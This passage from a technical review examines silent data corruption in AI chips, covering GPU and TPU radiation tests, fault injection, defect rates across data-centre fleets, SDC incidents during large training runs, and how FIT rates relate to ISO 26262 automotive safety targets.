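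DUEs were more frequent than SDCs in every configuration, the opposite of the Coral results. The team suggests that faults often crash the program when the GPU synchronizes with the host processor. Enabling ECC raised the K40's DUE rate by up to 30%, because ECC turns double bit flips into DUEs.

ECC cut the SDC rates of the K40's three networks by only 14% to 22%. For YOLOv1, the critical share of SDCs rose from 8% without ECC to 61% with it. The team's explanation, that ECC removes mostly harmless errors and leaves dangerous ones from unprotected circuits, can't account for such a large increase. For every 100 SDCs without ECC, 8 were critical. With ECC, 79 SDCs remain, so even if all 21 that disappeared were harmless, the critical share would rise only to about 10%.

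Taken literally, the percentages imply that ECC increased the number of critical SDCs sixfold, from 8 to 48, and those for Faster R-CNN imply a fourfold increase. ECC has no obvious way to create critical errors, so a small number of events or a difference between the test runs seems a more likely cause. The relative FIT rates don't show how many events each percentage is based on.

The GPUs also produced more complex errors than the Coral. In matrix multiplications, a single neutron usually corrupted several output values, often in a rectangular block. A fault in the circuit that schedules a warp (a group of 32 threads) can affect the whole warp, and ECC doesn't protect that circuit.

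### Comparing beams with fault injection

The same team tried to reproduce the V100's errors in software. They modified NVBitFI to inject four types of fault into YOLOv3: a single flipped bit, a random value in one register, random values across a whole warp, and zeros across a whole warp. They ran 2,000 injections of each type for each number format. The table compares the critical shares. The injection figures are approximate because they are derived from ratios in the paper.

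| Source of the faults | 16-bit YOLOv3 | 32-bit YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |
| Mix of all four injected types | 24% | 27% |
| Single flipped bits only | 7% | 3% |

The share of errors that were critical was 3.5 times lower with single-bit injection than with the mix at 16-bit precision, and 8.7 times lower at 32-bit. The mix gave a share close to the one measured in the beam. The team concludes that injecting only single-bit flips leads to an underestimate of how often errors are critical.

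The close match is weaker evidence than it appears. The team injected faults only while the network processed video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam, which probably raised the injection percentages. Also, the beam percentages are shares of SDCs, but the injection percentages appear to be shares of all injected faults, because the critical share and the total SDC probability are both about 3% for single flips in the 32-bit network.

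Beam tests and fault simulations may agree better on the total SDC rate than on the share of SDCs that are critical. In a 2021 comparison on GPUs, Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues found that most SDC rates predicted from simulation were within a factor of five of the measured rates. That is accurate enough to identify a very unreliable program, but a prediction of 5 FIT would not show that a chip meets a limit of 10 FIT.

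The gaps exist partly because neutrons also hit schedulers, memory buffers and other circuits that NVBitFI can't reach, and partly because a single flip in one register never produces the blocks of wrong values that the beam did. In their gate-level study of permanent faults, Tung and colleagues made the same criticism of single flips.

Any prediction from fault injection also needs a raw fault rate, which manufacturers rarely publish for a GPU's internal circuits. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* measures the missing rates in a beam. The study ran small programs on a K40 GPU, each repeating one type of instruction, to find how often that type fails, and used the results to model larger programs. It had only one GPU and just over fifteen hours of beam time, so the error bars were wide.

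### A data-centre chip for orbit

Google is considering data centres on satellites, so it tested the effects of radiation on a much larger chip, its Trillium TPU for data centres. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used a beam of 67 MeV protons at the University of California, Davis. Google used protons because they make up much of the radiation in the planned orbit, about 650 km up.

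Space engineers usually measure radiation by the energy a material absorbs, in rads. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, the team expects a dose of about 150 rad per year. The chip had an SDC about once every 17 rad while running a transformer model. At that rate, each chip would have about 8.8 SDCs per year in orbit, or one every six weeks, which is about 1 million FIT.

Google converts the result to about one failure in 3 million inferences, assuming one inference per second, and considers this probably acceptable for inference. Training is a harder case because many chips work on the same calculation for weeks. At this rate, a thousand chips would have about one SDC per hour, and Google says the effect on training needs further study.

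Trillium's main memory had an uncorrectable error about once every 44 rad. The team counted 203 errors, so chance could shift this rate by about 14% either way. In orbit, these errors would stop a chip's work three or four times a year. Cumulative damage was less of a concern, because the memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, compared with the 750 rad expected over five years, and the other tests on one chip still ran correctly at 15,000 rad.

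The test also gives a rough estimate of Trillium's FIT rate on the ground. One SDC per 17 rad corresponds to a cross-section of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ cm². If neutrons at sea level were as likely to cause an SDC as the protons in the test, the SDC rate in New York would be about 97 FIT. This is close to the 100 FIT per chip assumed earlier for a language model service, so that assumption is plausible for a modern data-centre chip.

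The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a few, because atmospheric neutrons have a much wider range of energies. It also can't be compared directly with the Coral's 219 to 716 FIT, because the Coral tests counted any difference in the output, while Google's stopped at the first "significant" error.

### What a beam test leaves out

A beam test shows the chip's output but not where the particle struck. It also can't count masked faults, so it gives an SDC FIT rate without an SDC probability. To find out which circuit or layer to protect, an engineer still needs fault injection or a method like Coelho and colleagues' tests of separate parts.

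The result applies to one program on one chip. On the Coral, the SDC FIT rate more than tripled between ResNet-50 and MobileNet. A company that replaces its network after the test can't assume the old rate still holds.

Beam tests also miss some natural soft errors. JEDEC's *Test Method for Beam Accelerated Soft Error Rate* (2021) covers fast and thermal neutrons, but its results can't predict errors from alpha particles, which cause about a third of the soft errors in AMD's 16 nm memory blocks. JEDEC designed the method for memories and flip-flops, and warns that it may not suit more complex devices. A neural network accelerator is far more complex, so research teams have to decide for themselves which programs to run and what to count as an error.

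Beam tests also reveal almost nothing about hidden defects and ageing. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* attributes most of the SDCs in large training runs to these two causes. A few days in a beam don't reproduce years of wear, and the samples are usually too small to include a chip with a rare defect. Each Coral study used four chips. If one chip in a thousand were defective, 99.6% of samples that size would contain no defective chip.

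## What do chips in data centres show?

Companies with hundreds of thousands of chips in service can count defects too rare for a beam test to catch. Google has published the most detailed count. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 of every million compute chips in Google's data centres have a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed. The industry expects 100 to 500 per million at most. About 1,000 per million are SDC-causing chips, on which Google has found at least one bug-free workload that silently gives wrong results. Both figures cover a chip's whole life in service, including defects that cause errors only after months of use.

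### Counting the bad chips

The figure of 5,000 comes from replacements. Google replaces about 0.5% of its chips because of such defects, not counting those replaced for other reasons, such as design bugs. It doesn't fully diagnose most of them, because replacing a chip is cheaper. It sends fewer than 10% back to the manufacturers, choosing the most interesting cases. The manufacturers couldn't reproduce a fault in 36% of the chips they received, so some of the replaced chips may have been healthy.

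Google runs extensive tests on a subset of the replaced chips to find the ones that cause SDC. The table shows the results for 11 platforms from several vendors, made in processes from 22 nm to 5 nm.

| Generation | SDC-causing chips per million, by platform |
|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 318; 1,175; 653 |
| 2 | 1,097; 794; 1,605 |
| 3 | 1,096; 495; 345; 1,857 |
| 4 (newest) | 625 |

The newer generations went through more factory testing but don't clearly have fewer bad chips. The comparison is rough because older platforms have had more time to develop faults and Google's tests have improved.

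These counts are lower bounds. A chip counts as SDC-causing only if it makes an error during a test, and a defect may need a particular program, temperature or voltage to cause errors. Several times, Google's engineers found many more bad chips by testing further after new detections had slowed and their tests seemed to have caught nearly everything. A platform's low count may reflect weaker tests rather than fewer bad chips.

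Reports on CPUs from other companies give similar numbers. Meta (2025) puts silent errors at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from soft errors. It gives no time period for either figure, so neither can be converted to a FIT rate. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied more than a million processors at Alibaba and found 361 defective chips per million. Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors* also cites this figure.

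The research blog Computer Architecture Today summarizes reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba as showing that about 1 CPU in 1,000 silently corrupts data. Alibaba's figure is about a third of that, but it is within the range of Google's platforms. Each company used its own tests on chips of different ages, so Alibaba's lower figure doesn't show that it bought better processors.

### How often a bad chip errs

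Google also measured how often chips known to cause SDC produce incorrect outputs. For CPUs, its engineers ran a large number of test programs on SDC-causing chips from two of the 11 platforms and checked the outputs. The median chip produced 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or one every 1,220 hours.

Test programs may strain a chip more or less than ordinary work does, so Google also checked defective machine-learning accelerators while they trained models. It added fine-grained checks to thousands of training workloads, covering 1% of the running time. The median rate was 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, so a typical defective accelerator produces an incorrect output about once every 1,100 hours, or every six or seven weeks of continuous work.

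This rate is per hour of checking, not per hour of operation. If checks cover 1% of the running time, a single chip would have to run for more than twelve years to accumulate 1,100 checked hours. In that time, it would make about 100 errors and the checks would catch one. Google gives only the medians, without the number of chips or the spread between them.

An incorrect output here is also less serious than a wrong answer from a finished model, because the fine-grained checks detect errors in individual parts of the training calculation.

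### The fleet average

If one chip in 1,000 behaves like the median bad accelerator and the others never err, the fleet average is

0.001 × 916,000 ≈ 900 FIT.

The average of 900 FIT is about 90 times the 10 FIT automotive limit and nine times the rough soft-error estimate for Google's Trillium chip. But no chip in this fleet has a rate close to that average. One chip in 1,000 has a rate about a thousand times higher, and the rest have a rate of zero, though in a real fleet they would still have soft errors. The table compares a million chips from this fleet with a million chips that each have the average rate, all running for a year.

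| | Every chip at 916 FIT | One chip in 1,000 at 916,000 FIT |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors in the year | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chips with at least one error | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors per affected chip | Nearly always one | About eight |

A customer who rents 1,000 chips from the second fleet has a 37% chance of getting no bad chips and a 26% chance of getting two or more.

The figure of 900 FIT is not an average, because it uses a median. Suppose five bad chips have rates of 1,000, 50,000, 916,000, 20 million and 1 billion FIT. The median is 916,000, but the mean is about 204 million, nearly all of it from the worst chip, which errs once an hour. If one chip in 1,000 were bad and the bad chips had this mix of rates, the fleet average would be about 204,000 FIT. At least half of the bad chips err at the median rate or faster, so the mean is at least half the median, but the median puts no upper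 limit on the mean.

Real defects vary at least as much as those in the example. ByteDance's engineers repeatedly replayed the workloads that had exposed its defective GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* reports that the share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from 100% to one in 100 million. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* compared 15 defective machines with healthy ones, value by value, during training. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. On another, the only errors were in a different type of calculation, affecting about one value in 135 trillion.

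Google also removes bad chips once it finds them, whereas the calculation assumes that they stay in use. Suppose chips stay in service for five years and each bad one produces errors for two months before its removal. Then only about 33 chips per million are bad and in use at any moment, and the average falls from about 900 FIT to about 30. The published figures don't include how long the bad chips had been producing errors, so it isn't possible to tell from them which average is closer to the true one.

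### What training runs record

Large training runs give a more direct estimate, since their operators log every interruption. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training. Meta attributed six of them to SDCs. The largest model trained on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). That makes 54 × 24 × 16,384 ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours, and

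6 / 21.2 million × 10⁹ ≈ 280 FIT.

With only six events, a 95% Poisson interval runs from about 100 to 615 FIT. The interval should be wider if several of the interruptions came from the same GPU.

The Llama 3 rate comes from training and counts only SDCs that someone noticed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a system later deployed at ByteDance that checks calculations during training and confirms suspected errors by comparing repeated calculations bit by bit. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 SDC incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as an undefined value in the training loss (the measure of the model's error), which suggests that most SDCs go unnoticed without such checks. If Meta also noticed just one SDC in six, the Llama 3 rate would be about 1,700 FIT, but nobody knows whether the same proportion applies.

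Meta later reported on a larger training job in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). On about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and SDCs caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. The paper doesn't state the GPU-hours, but its rate of 2.3 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers per day implies about 56 million, with eight GPUs per server.

| Record | What counts as a failure | Failures | Failures per billion GPU-hours |
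|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Interruption attributed to an SDC | 6 | 280 |
| ByteDance, Aegis | SDC incident confirmed by Aegis | 18 | 510 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Interruption from a numerical error or SDC | 37 | 660 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Server responsible for such interruptions | 7 | 120 |

The last two rows come from the same job. Meta's engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, so the rate is more than five times higher when counting interruptions than when counting faulty machines. None of the rows is a count of individual wrong values, and one incident may involve thousands of them.

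It is partly luck that these rates are similar to the 900 FIT calculated from Google's figures. Google's median is based on incorrect outputs from chips already known to be bad, while the training records cover incidents across a whole pool of chips. ByteDance had also put its GPUs through strict stress tests before training, which removed the most obviously faulty ones.

Other operators have published less. Google estimated that an SDC occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, but this can't be converted to a FIT rate without the number of chips. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes SDCs as one of the new problems that the company's engineers had to solve in its first large training clusters with AMD GPUs. The paper reports that the overall rate of training failures has more than halved from its peak, but gives no separate rate for SDCs.

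### Errors that come back

If the 37 interruptions in Meta's job had struck its roughly 4,000 servers independently, there would have been about a 15% chance that at least one server would have been hit more than once. All 37 came from seven servers, which rules out independent failures. An SDC from a defect makes another on the same chip much more likely.

The rate also changes when operators remove bad chips. Aegis found 13 of its 18 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, a fall from about 740 to 290 FIT. Lei and colleagues attribute the fall to removing faulty GPUs. That explanation is sensible, but the numbers are small. If the rate were constant, at least 13 of 18 independent incidents would occur in the first half about 5% of the time.

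New faults keep appearing after deployment. Of the 23 defective GPUs in *SDCs in the Wild*, about a quarter failed in tests before deployment, another quarter within two months of deployment, 10% within six months and 40% after around a year. After a GPU began to produce silent errors, its error rate usually rose.

ByteDance and Google disagree about the cause. ByteDance blames wear, and the manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues attribute Google's later failures to manufacturing defects that worsen in service, because most of these failures appear well before a chip should wear out. A year is early in the life of a data-centre chip, so the timing of ByteDance's failures also fits Google's explanation.

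Even on a single bad chip, errors don't occur at a steady rate. Two of the machines in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* ran without errors for most of the training time, but then produced many wrong values at once. Two others had a burst of errors in the first few steps, possibly because starting a job puts more load on the system. ByteDance restarted one training job ten times from the same saved state, and a defective GPU caused the loss to jump in six of the runs, at different steps.

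Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that a diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault. After a reboot, the GPU passed every offline test. A month later, the silent errors returned and the tool reported the same fault. An error rate measured during that month would have been close to zero.

### Inference fleets

No operator has published a measured rate of silent data corruption for a fleet of chips running inference. Meta says silent errors in inference can affect thousands of users and influence the output of recommendation systems and language models. It also says an inference cluster can't go back into use until engineers have found the faulty machine, and that the search can involve hundreds of engineers.

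The Open Compute Project, an industry body that works on data-centre hardware, has a group devoted to silent data corruption (SDC). The group's members include Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Arm, according to the project's *Computing's Hidden Menace*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*, an article that promotes a chip-monitoring product, summarizes a paper on SDC in AI that the project published in 2025. According to this summary, faulty inference hardware could affect thousands of users per hour, and many questions about detection remain open. The figure refers to the possible effect of one persistent fault and doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

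Inference errors are harder to count because there is often no exact result to compare against. A training team can return to a saved state and repeat the same steps on other chips, but a language model service rarely can because rounding varies from batch to batch. *When the Hardware Lies* (tianpan.co, 2026) cites a test in which a popular open model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different answers. A service that flagged every difference as a possible hardware fault would raise too many alarms to investigate.

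Error measurements from training are an uncertain substitute for measurements from inference, because training includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, and inference doesn't. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 12 of the 15 defective machines made errors in the test that compared individual calculations, and three of those 12 made them only in the backward pass. Those three would have made no errors during inference with the same programs and data.

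Errors also depend on the number format. ByteDance examined four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats tested, but three failed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and two failed with 8-bit integers. A defective chip could therefore harm one version of a model but not another.

We can at least use Google's training figure to estimate what one bad chip might do. In the earlier language model example, eight chips with 100 FIT each work on one 60-second response at a time, and a harmful fault occurs in one response in 75 million. If one of the eight were a median bad accelerator, the group would make an error in about one response in 65,000. Many of those errors wouldn't change the text, but the users assigned to that group would have more than a thousand times the risk of everyone else.

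### Better measures for defects

Three quantities describe defects better than a single FIT rate does: the number of bad chips per million, the error rate of each bad chip, and the time until someone detects it. Together they give the expected number of errors:

errors per million chips = bad chips per million × errors per hour on a bad chip × hours until detection.

Meta's Fleetscanner tests every machine in the fleet every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. Suppose 1,000 chips in a million become defective, each makes one error every 1,100 hours, and a test every 60 days always finds the fault. A defective chip then runs for 30 days on average before it is found, and the 1,000 chips make about 660 errors in total.

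At ByteDance, however, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. If the tests in this example miss 60% of the bad chips, and those chips stay in use for a year, the total rises from 660 errors to about 5,100, and the missed chips cause 95% of them. The chips that tests miss may produce errors less often than the ones they catch, which would reduce the total.

Running the same test more often therefore does little to find a defect that the test can't trigger. Lei and colleagues tried the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight machines that had produced silent errors in training. The diagnostics took hours and identified two of the eight, while Aegis identified all eight over ten training runs on each machine. The comparison was bound to favour Aegis because the machines had already passed ByteDance's offline tests, but operators still have to find machines that pass such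 tests.

Operators also look for faulty chips while machines are in service. Meta's Ripple runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Its Hardware Sentinel looks for suspicious patterns in program errors and finds 41% more than the testing methods do. Google flags processor cores with too many crashes, for example when a machine's operating system has crashed at least five times in 30 days, in at least three different places in the code, with at least 80% of the crashes on one core. Later tests found silent errors on more than 70% of the flagged cores. On one large Google platform, tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines, while such signs of trouble in service revealed 49%.

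Better detection can make the first of the three measures, the defect count, look worse. If an operator improves its tests and finds 1,500 bad chips per million instead of 1,000, its published count rises by half, even though its fleet now contains fewer undetected bad chips. The time to detection would show the improvement, but it is the hardest of the three to measure because the operator rarely knows when a chip made its first silent error. If the operator has kept the inputs and correct results of old work, it can rerun that work on the chip after removing it to narrow down the date.

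## Does a low FIT rate mean that a deployed model is safe?

Whether a chip is below 10 FIT does not determine whether the car using it is safe, although research on chips for self-driving cars often treats that figure as the line between safe and unsafe. The figure comes from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which sets a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for ASIL D, the strictest of its four grades. The target concerns hardware failures that make a vehicle dangerous, and a wrong label from one chip may or may not do that.

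### What the ASIL D target covers

Under ISO 26262, engineers start with the hazards of a whole function, such as a car steering itself into oncoming traffic. They estimate how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in situations where it could occur, and how well the driver could prevent it. These three estimates determine the ASIL, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes. The engineers then write a safety goal to prevent the hazard. In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), for example, the goal is to avoid following an unsafe trajectory, and it is rated ASIL D.

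Each of the three stricter grades comes with numerical targets for the hardware, which Texas Instruments (2020) lists:

| Grade | Violations of the safety goal | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | At most 100 FIT | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| ASIL C | At most 100 FIT | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| ASIL D | At most 10 FIT | At least 99% | At least 90% |

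The FIT column limits how often random hardware failures violate the safety goal. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* includes both lasting damage and soft errors among random failures, so both count toward the same 10 FIT limit. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) notes that the 2018 edition of the standard expresses the target as an average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime of the "item". The item is the complete system behind the function, which for automatic braking would include the camera, the computer, the power supply and the electronics that operate the brakes.

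The two percentages measure how well the design handles faults. A single-point fault violates the safety goal by itself and is not covered by any safety mechanism. A latent fault does harm only in combination with another fault. Renesas's example is a broken clock monitor, which matters only if the clock also fails.

Detecting faults therefore helps a design meet the target. Suppose a computer has 1,000 FIT of faults that could violate the goal, and its checks catch 99% of them in time to bring the car to a safe state. The remaining 10 FIT just meets the target if nothing else in the system fails. If the computer had 5,000 FIT of such faults and the same checks, it would still meet the 99% requirement but miss the target, because 50 FIT would remain.

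Redundancy also matters, because two computers that each fail at 100 times the limit can form a system that meets it. If a car runs for 10,000 hours in its lifetime, a computer with a constant failure rate of 1,000 FIT has a 1% chance of failing in that time. If the car has two such computers, each able to drive it alone, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, even if nobody notices or repairs the first failure. Over 10,000 hours, that averages 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT, which meets the limit.

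Manufacturers don't have to calculate an overall probability to show that the remaining risk is low enough. The hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2011) allows them to study how each individual fault could lead to a violation instead. Infineon describes the same choice in the 2018 edition.

### A limit for one chip

Research papers often treat this system target as a limit on soft errors in a single chip. Li and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the standard "suggests" an SDC FIT rate below 10 for the chip that runs the network. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that it "requires" a soft-error rate below 10 FIT, regardless of the network or its accuracy, and cited a 2016 workshop keynote for the number.

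Two of the published paper's sentences about the limit have footnotes marking them as changed from the version the conference accepted. Both sentences now use "suggests". The footnotes don't give the original wording or the reason for the change. The sentence with "requires" has no footnote of this kind. The 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues again describes 10 FIT as a requirement on soft errors in the chip.

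This reading is more lenient than the standard because it allows one chip to use up the whole system's allowance, and soft errors to use up the share meant for permanent faults. It is also stricter because it counts every changed label as a failure, including those that later checks would catch or that would never affect the car's driving. Neither an SDC FIT rate of 8 nor one of 157 therefore shows whether a car meets ASIL D.

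Safety engineers can also blur the distinction. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) refers to 10 FIT for ASIL D "components", but then describes several components sharing one budget. In its example, the maker of a control unit specifies 3 FIT for all faults in the unit, whether or not they violate a safety goal, which leaves 7 FIT for the rest of the hardware.

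The same issue arises with robots. Shah and colleagues use IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives. They list limits from 10,000 FIT for the standard's lowest safety level to 10 FIT for its highest, and note that these limits apply to the entire electronic system, not only to the chip they studied.

### Dividing the budget for Arm's Ethos-U55

In 2024, Tyagi and colleagues calculated a share of the 10 FIT for Arm's Ethos-U55, a commercial accelerator for small devices. They injected circuit-level faults into four sizes of the accelerator, with 32 to 256 multiply-accumulate units, running three networks. For the two networks that classify images, they counted a fault as an SDC if it changed the top label. For the third, Wav2Letter, which turns speech into text, they counted a "decrease" in the word error rate as an SDC, presumably meaning an increase.

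The team assumed that the accelerator was part of a larger chip like the one in Tesla's cars and that the larger chip had to stay below 10 FIT. It gave the accelerator a share of the budget equal to its share of the area. It then converted the budget into a limit per inference, using the running time of the slowest network, 0.3 milliseconds. For the smallest version, with 12% of the area, the calculation is

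10 FIT × 0.12 = 1.2 FIT,

1.2 × 0.0003 / (3.6 × 10¹²) = 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ per inference.

The paper lists the budget as 0.12 FIT, which would give a limit of 10⁻¹⁷. But its per-inference limits match the larger budget, so the error seems to be in the printed FIT values.

| Multiply-accumulate units | Share of chip area | Budget as printed | Budget recalculated | Limit per inference as printed | Limit recalculated |
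|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12% | 0.12 FIT | 1.2 FIT | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 64 | 14% | 0.14 FIT | 1.4 FIT | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 128 | 17% | 0.17 FIT | 1.7 FIT | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 256 | 27% | 0.27 FIT | 2.7 FIT | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The area shares look high, because an accelerator for wearables and security cameras is unlikely to take up an eighth of a self-driving car's main chip. If its real share were 1%, the budget would be 0.1 FIT and the limit about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸.

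Tyagi and colleagues conclude that all four versions miss the ASIL D limit but would satisfy ASIL B and C, whose limits are ten times higher. In the introduction, they give the SDC rate as lower than 10⁻¹⁶ per inference, which would meet all four ASIL D limits. But in the results they report at least 10⁻¹⁶ for every version, and in the abstract and conclusion they also say that the design falls short. The gap was not tiny, since even with 15% more area for protection, the accelerator had about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ SDCs per inference on the speech network, more than any of the ASIL D limits allow.

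Whether a network counts as safe depends heavily on how busy the accelerator is. The choice of 0.3 milliseconds is lenient for the faster networks, although the team calls it conservative. A network that needs only 0.1 milliseconds can run three times as often, so its limit would have to be a third as high to stay within the same hourly budget.

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second lowers the FIT rate because the accelerator, at 0.3 milliseconds per frame, works less than 1% of the time. Even 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ SDCs per inference would then give only 0.03 FIT, far below the 1.2 FIT budget, as long as faults do no harm while the accelerator is idle. A design that exceeds the budget when it runs continuously can therefore stay well within it when it serves one camera.

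Dividing the budget by area is also only a convention. The team's own results show that area is a poor guide to vulnerability, and it is an even worse guide to danger. A small circuit that sends steering commands could deserve a larger share of the budget than a big one that recognizes speech. The calculation also leaves out crashes, on the grounds that they are easier to detect, but an undetected crash could still violate a safety goal.

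### From a wrong output to a dangerous action

Most wrong outputs never reach the wheels. At 30 frames a second, a car at 33.5 metres per second (about 75 miles per hour) travels 1.1 metres per frame. If the network loses a truck for one frame and finds it again in the next, the software that tracks objects can ignore the gap. A radar may also still detect the truck. To turn an SDC FIT rate into a rate of dangerous events, one more probability is necessary:

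hazards per billion hours = SDC FIT rate × P(hazard, given an SDC).

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* comes closest to measuring the safety of a deployed model. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues ran two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, in a simulator. They counted a hazard when the car came within a metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or left its lane. They injected 2,400 faults into DriveAV's GPU instructions, one per drive, across three motorway scenarios. About 1.9% silently changed the throttle, brake or steering commands, but none caused a hazard.

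The team gives three reasons. First, the system recalculates its view of the road many times a second, so a transient error has little time to affect the car. Second, it combines data from several sensors and smooths its commands, which reduces the effect of a single wrong value. Third, a wrong command may do no harm on an empty stretch of road. DriveAV also has a separate network that looks for free space, so the car can avoid an object that it has mislabelled.

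But 1.9% of 2,400 is only about 46 drives with a silent error. With no hazards in 46 drives, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a silent error causes a hazard is about 6%. At that bound, a computer with 200 silent errors per billion hours would have 12 hazards per billion hours, which is more than the whole ASIL D target. The bound also applies only to these three scenarios.

Misclassified objects were rarer still and never altered the commands. The paper reports them in 0.02% of injections, but that would be less than one case in 2,400 injections, so the percentage probably has a different denominator. A few lasted for up to eight frames, or about a second at the simulator's 7.5 frames per second.

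The driving software crashed or hung in 7.35% of the injections, more often than it made a silent error. The team expects backup systems to handle these cases, but that is an assumption about the rest of the car. A moving car can't simply switch off. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* requires a system to keep its core functions for, say, ten seconds after a fault, during which a car at motorway speed covers more than 300 metres.

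Jha and colleagues' directed search chose its 561 critical errors from 98,400 candidates. Each candidate forced one variable, such as the throttle or the distance to an obstacle, to an extreme or wrong value. In simulation, 460 of the 561 errors caused a hazard, all of them in 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one of these scenes, another car cut in and reduced the safety margin from 20 metres to 2, and at that moment the error raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, causing a crash.

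The search worked by writing bad values directly into the software, so it doesn't show how often a bit flip would produce them.

Errors that persist are harder to recover from. In one test, Jha and colleagues held DriveAV's throttle at a wrong value for 30 consecutive frames, and the car compensated by braking afterward. When they did the same to Apollo late in a drive, the car didn't have enough distance left to stop and ended up in an unsafe position.

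When Qutub and colleagues tested permanent faults, a single stuck bit produced ghost objects that covered up to 83% of the image. A stuck bit could also make the detector continuously miss up to 64% of the objects it had previously found. A tracker that ignores one-frame errors would accept such ghosts as real.

Shah and colleagues estimate that about 0.3% of bit flips in the movement data stored on their robot chips would hide a collision with an obstacle that the sensors had detected. The estimate excludes flips that make the chip report a false collision, because these only make the robot take a detour. When a flip hides a collision, the robot will hit the obstacle only if it then chooses that movement, but the next camera frame won't correct the error because the faulty data stay on the chip until it reloads them.

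Another option is to measure harm directly. *AVFI* (2019), a fault-injection tool for simulated city driving, reports accidents per kilometre and the time between a fault and the traffic violation it causes. Both measures depend on the route and the traffic, which makes them realistic but inconvenient for a chip maker.

### The model's own mistakes

A network still makes mistakes on a chip with no hardware faults. A classifier that processes 30 frames a second and is wrong on 1% of them misclassifies 1,080 of the 108,000 frames it handles each hour, or about 10¹² frames over a billion hours. A silent data corruption (SDC) rate of 10 FIT adds ten more errors over the same period.

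None of the 10¹² wrong labels would appear in a FIT calculation, because no hardware has failed. Error correction doesn't help against them, and neither does a second chip running the same network, since both chips would give the same wrong label. ISO 26262 also explicitly excludes them. It covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and, according to ISO, does not cover a system's "nominal performance".

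Two other documents address this gap. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. Engineers following it look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the known ones, and gather evidence that the unknown ones are rare. According to *Risk Management Core*, it mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for judging whether a risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, is specifically about artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers inadequate outputs from a trained model, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

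Model errors need different measures because they cluster in time. A model may misclassify an unusual truck in every frame until the car has passed it. If each frame instead had an independent 1% chance of error, the probability of ten wrong frames in a row would be 10⁻²⁰, and tracking software would remove nearly all the danger. If each mistake lasts ten seconds, the 1,080 wrong frames an hour are only 3.6 separate mistakes, but each is far more dangerous than a single wrong frame. The error rate also changes with weather, place and traffic. Test results therefore have to include errors per encounter or per kilometre, for stated conditions.

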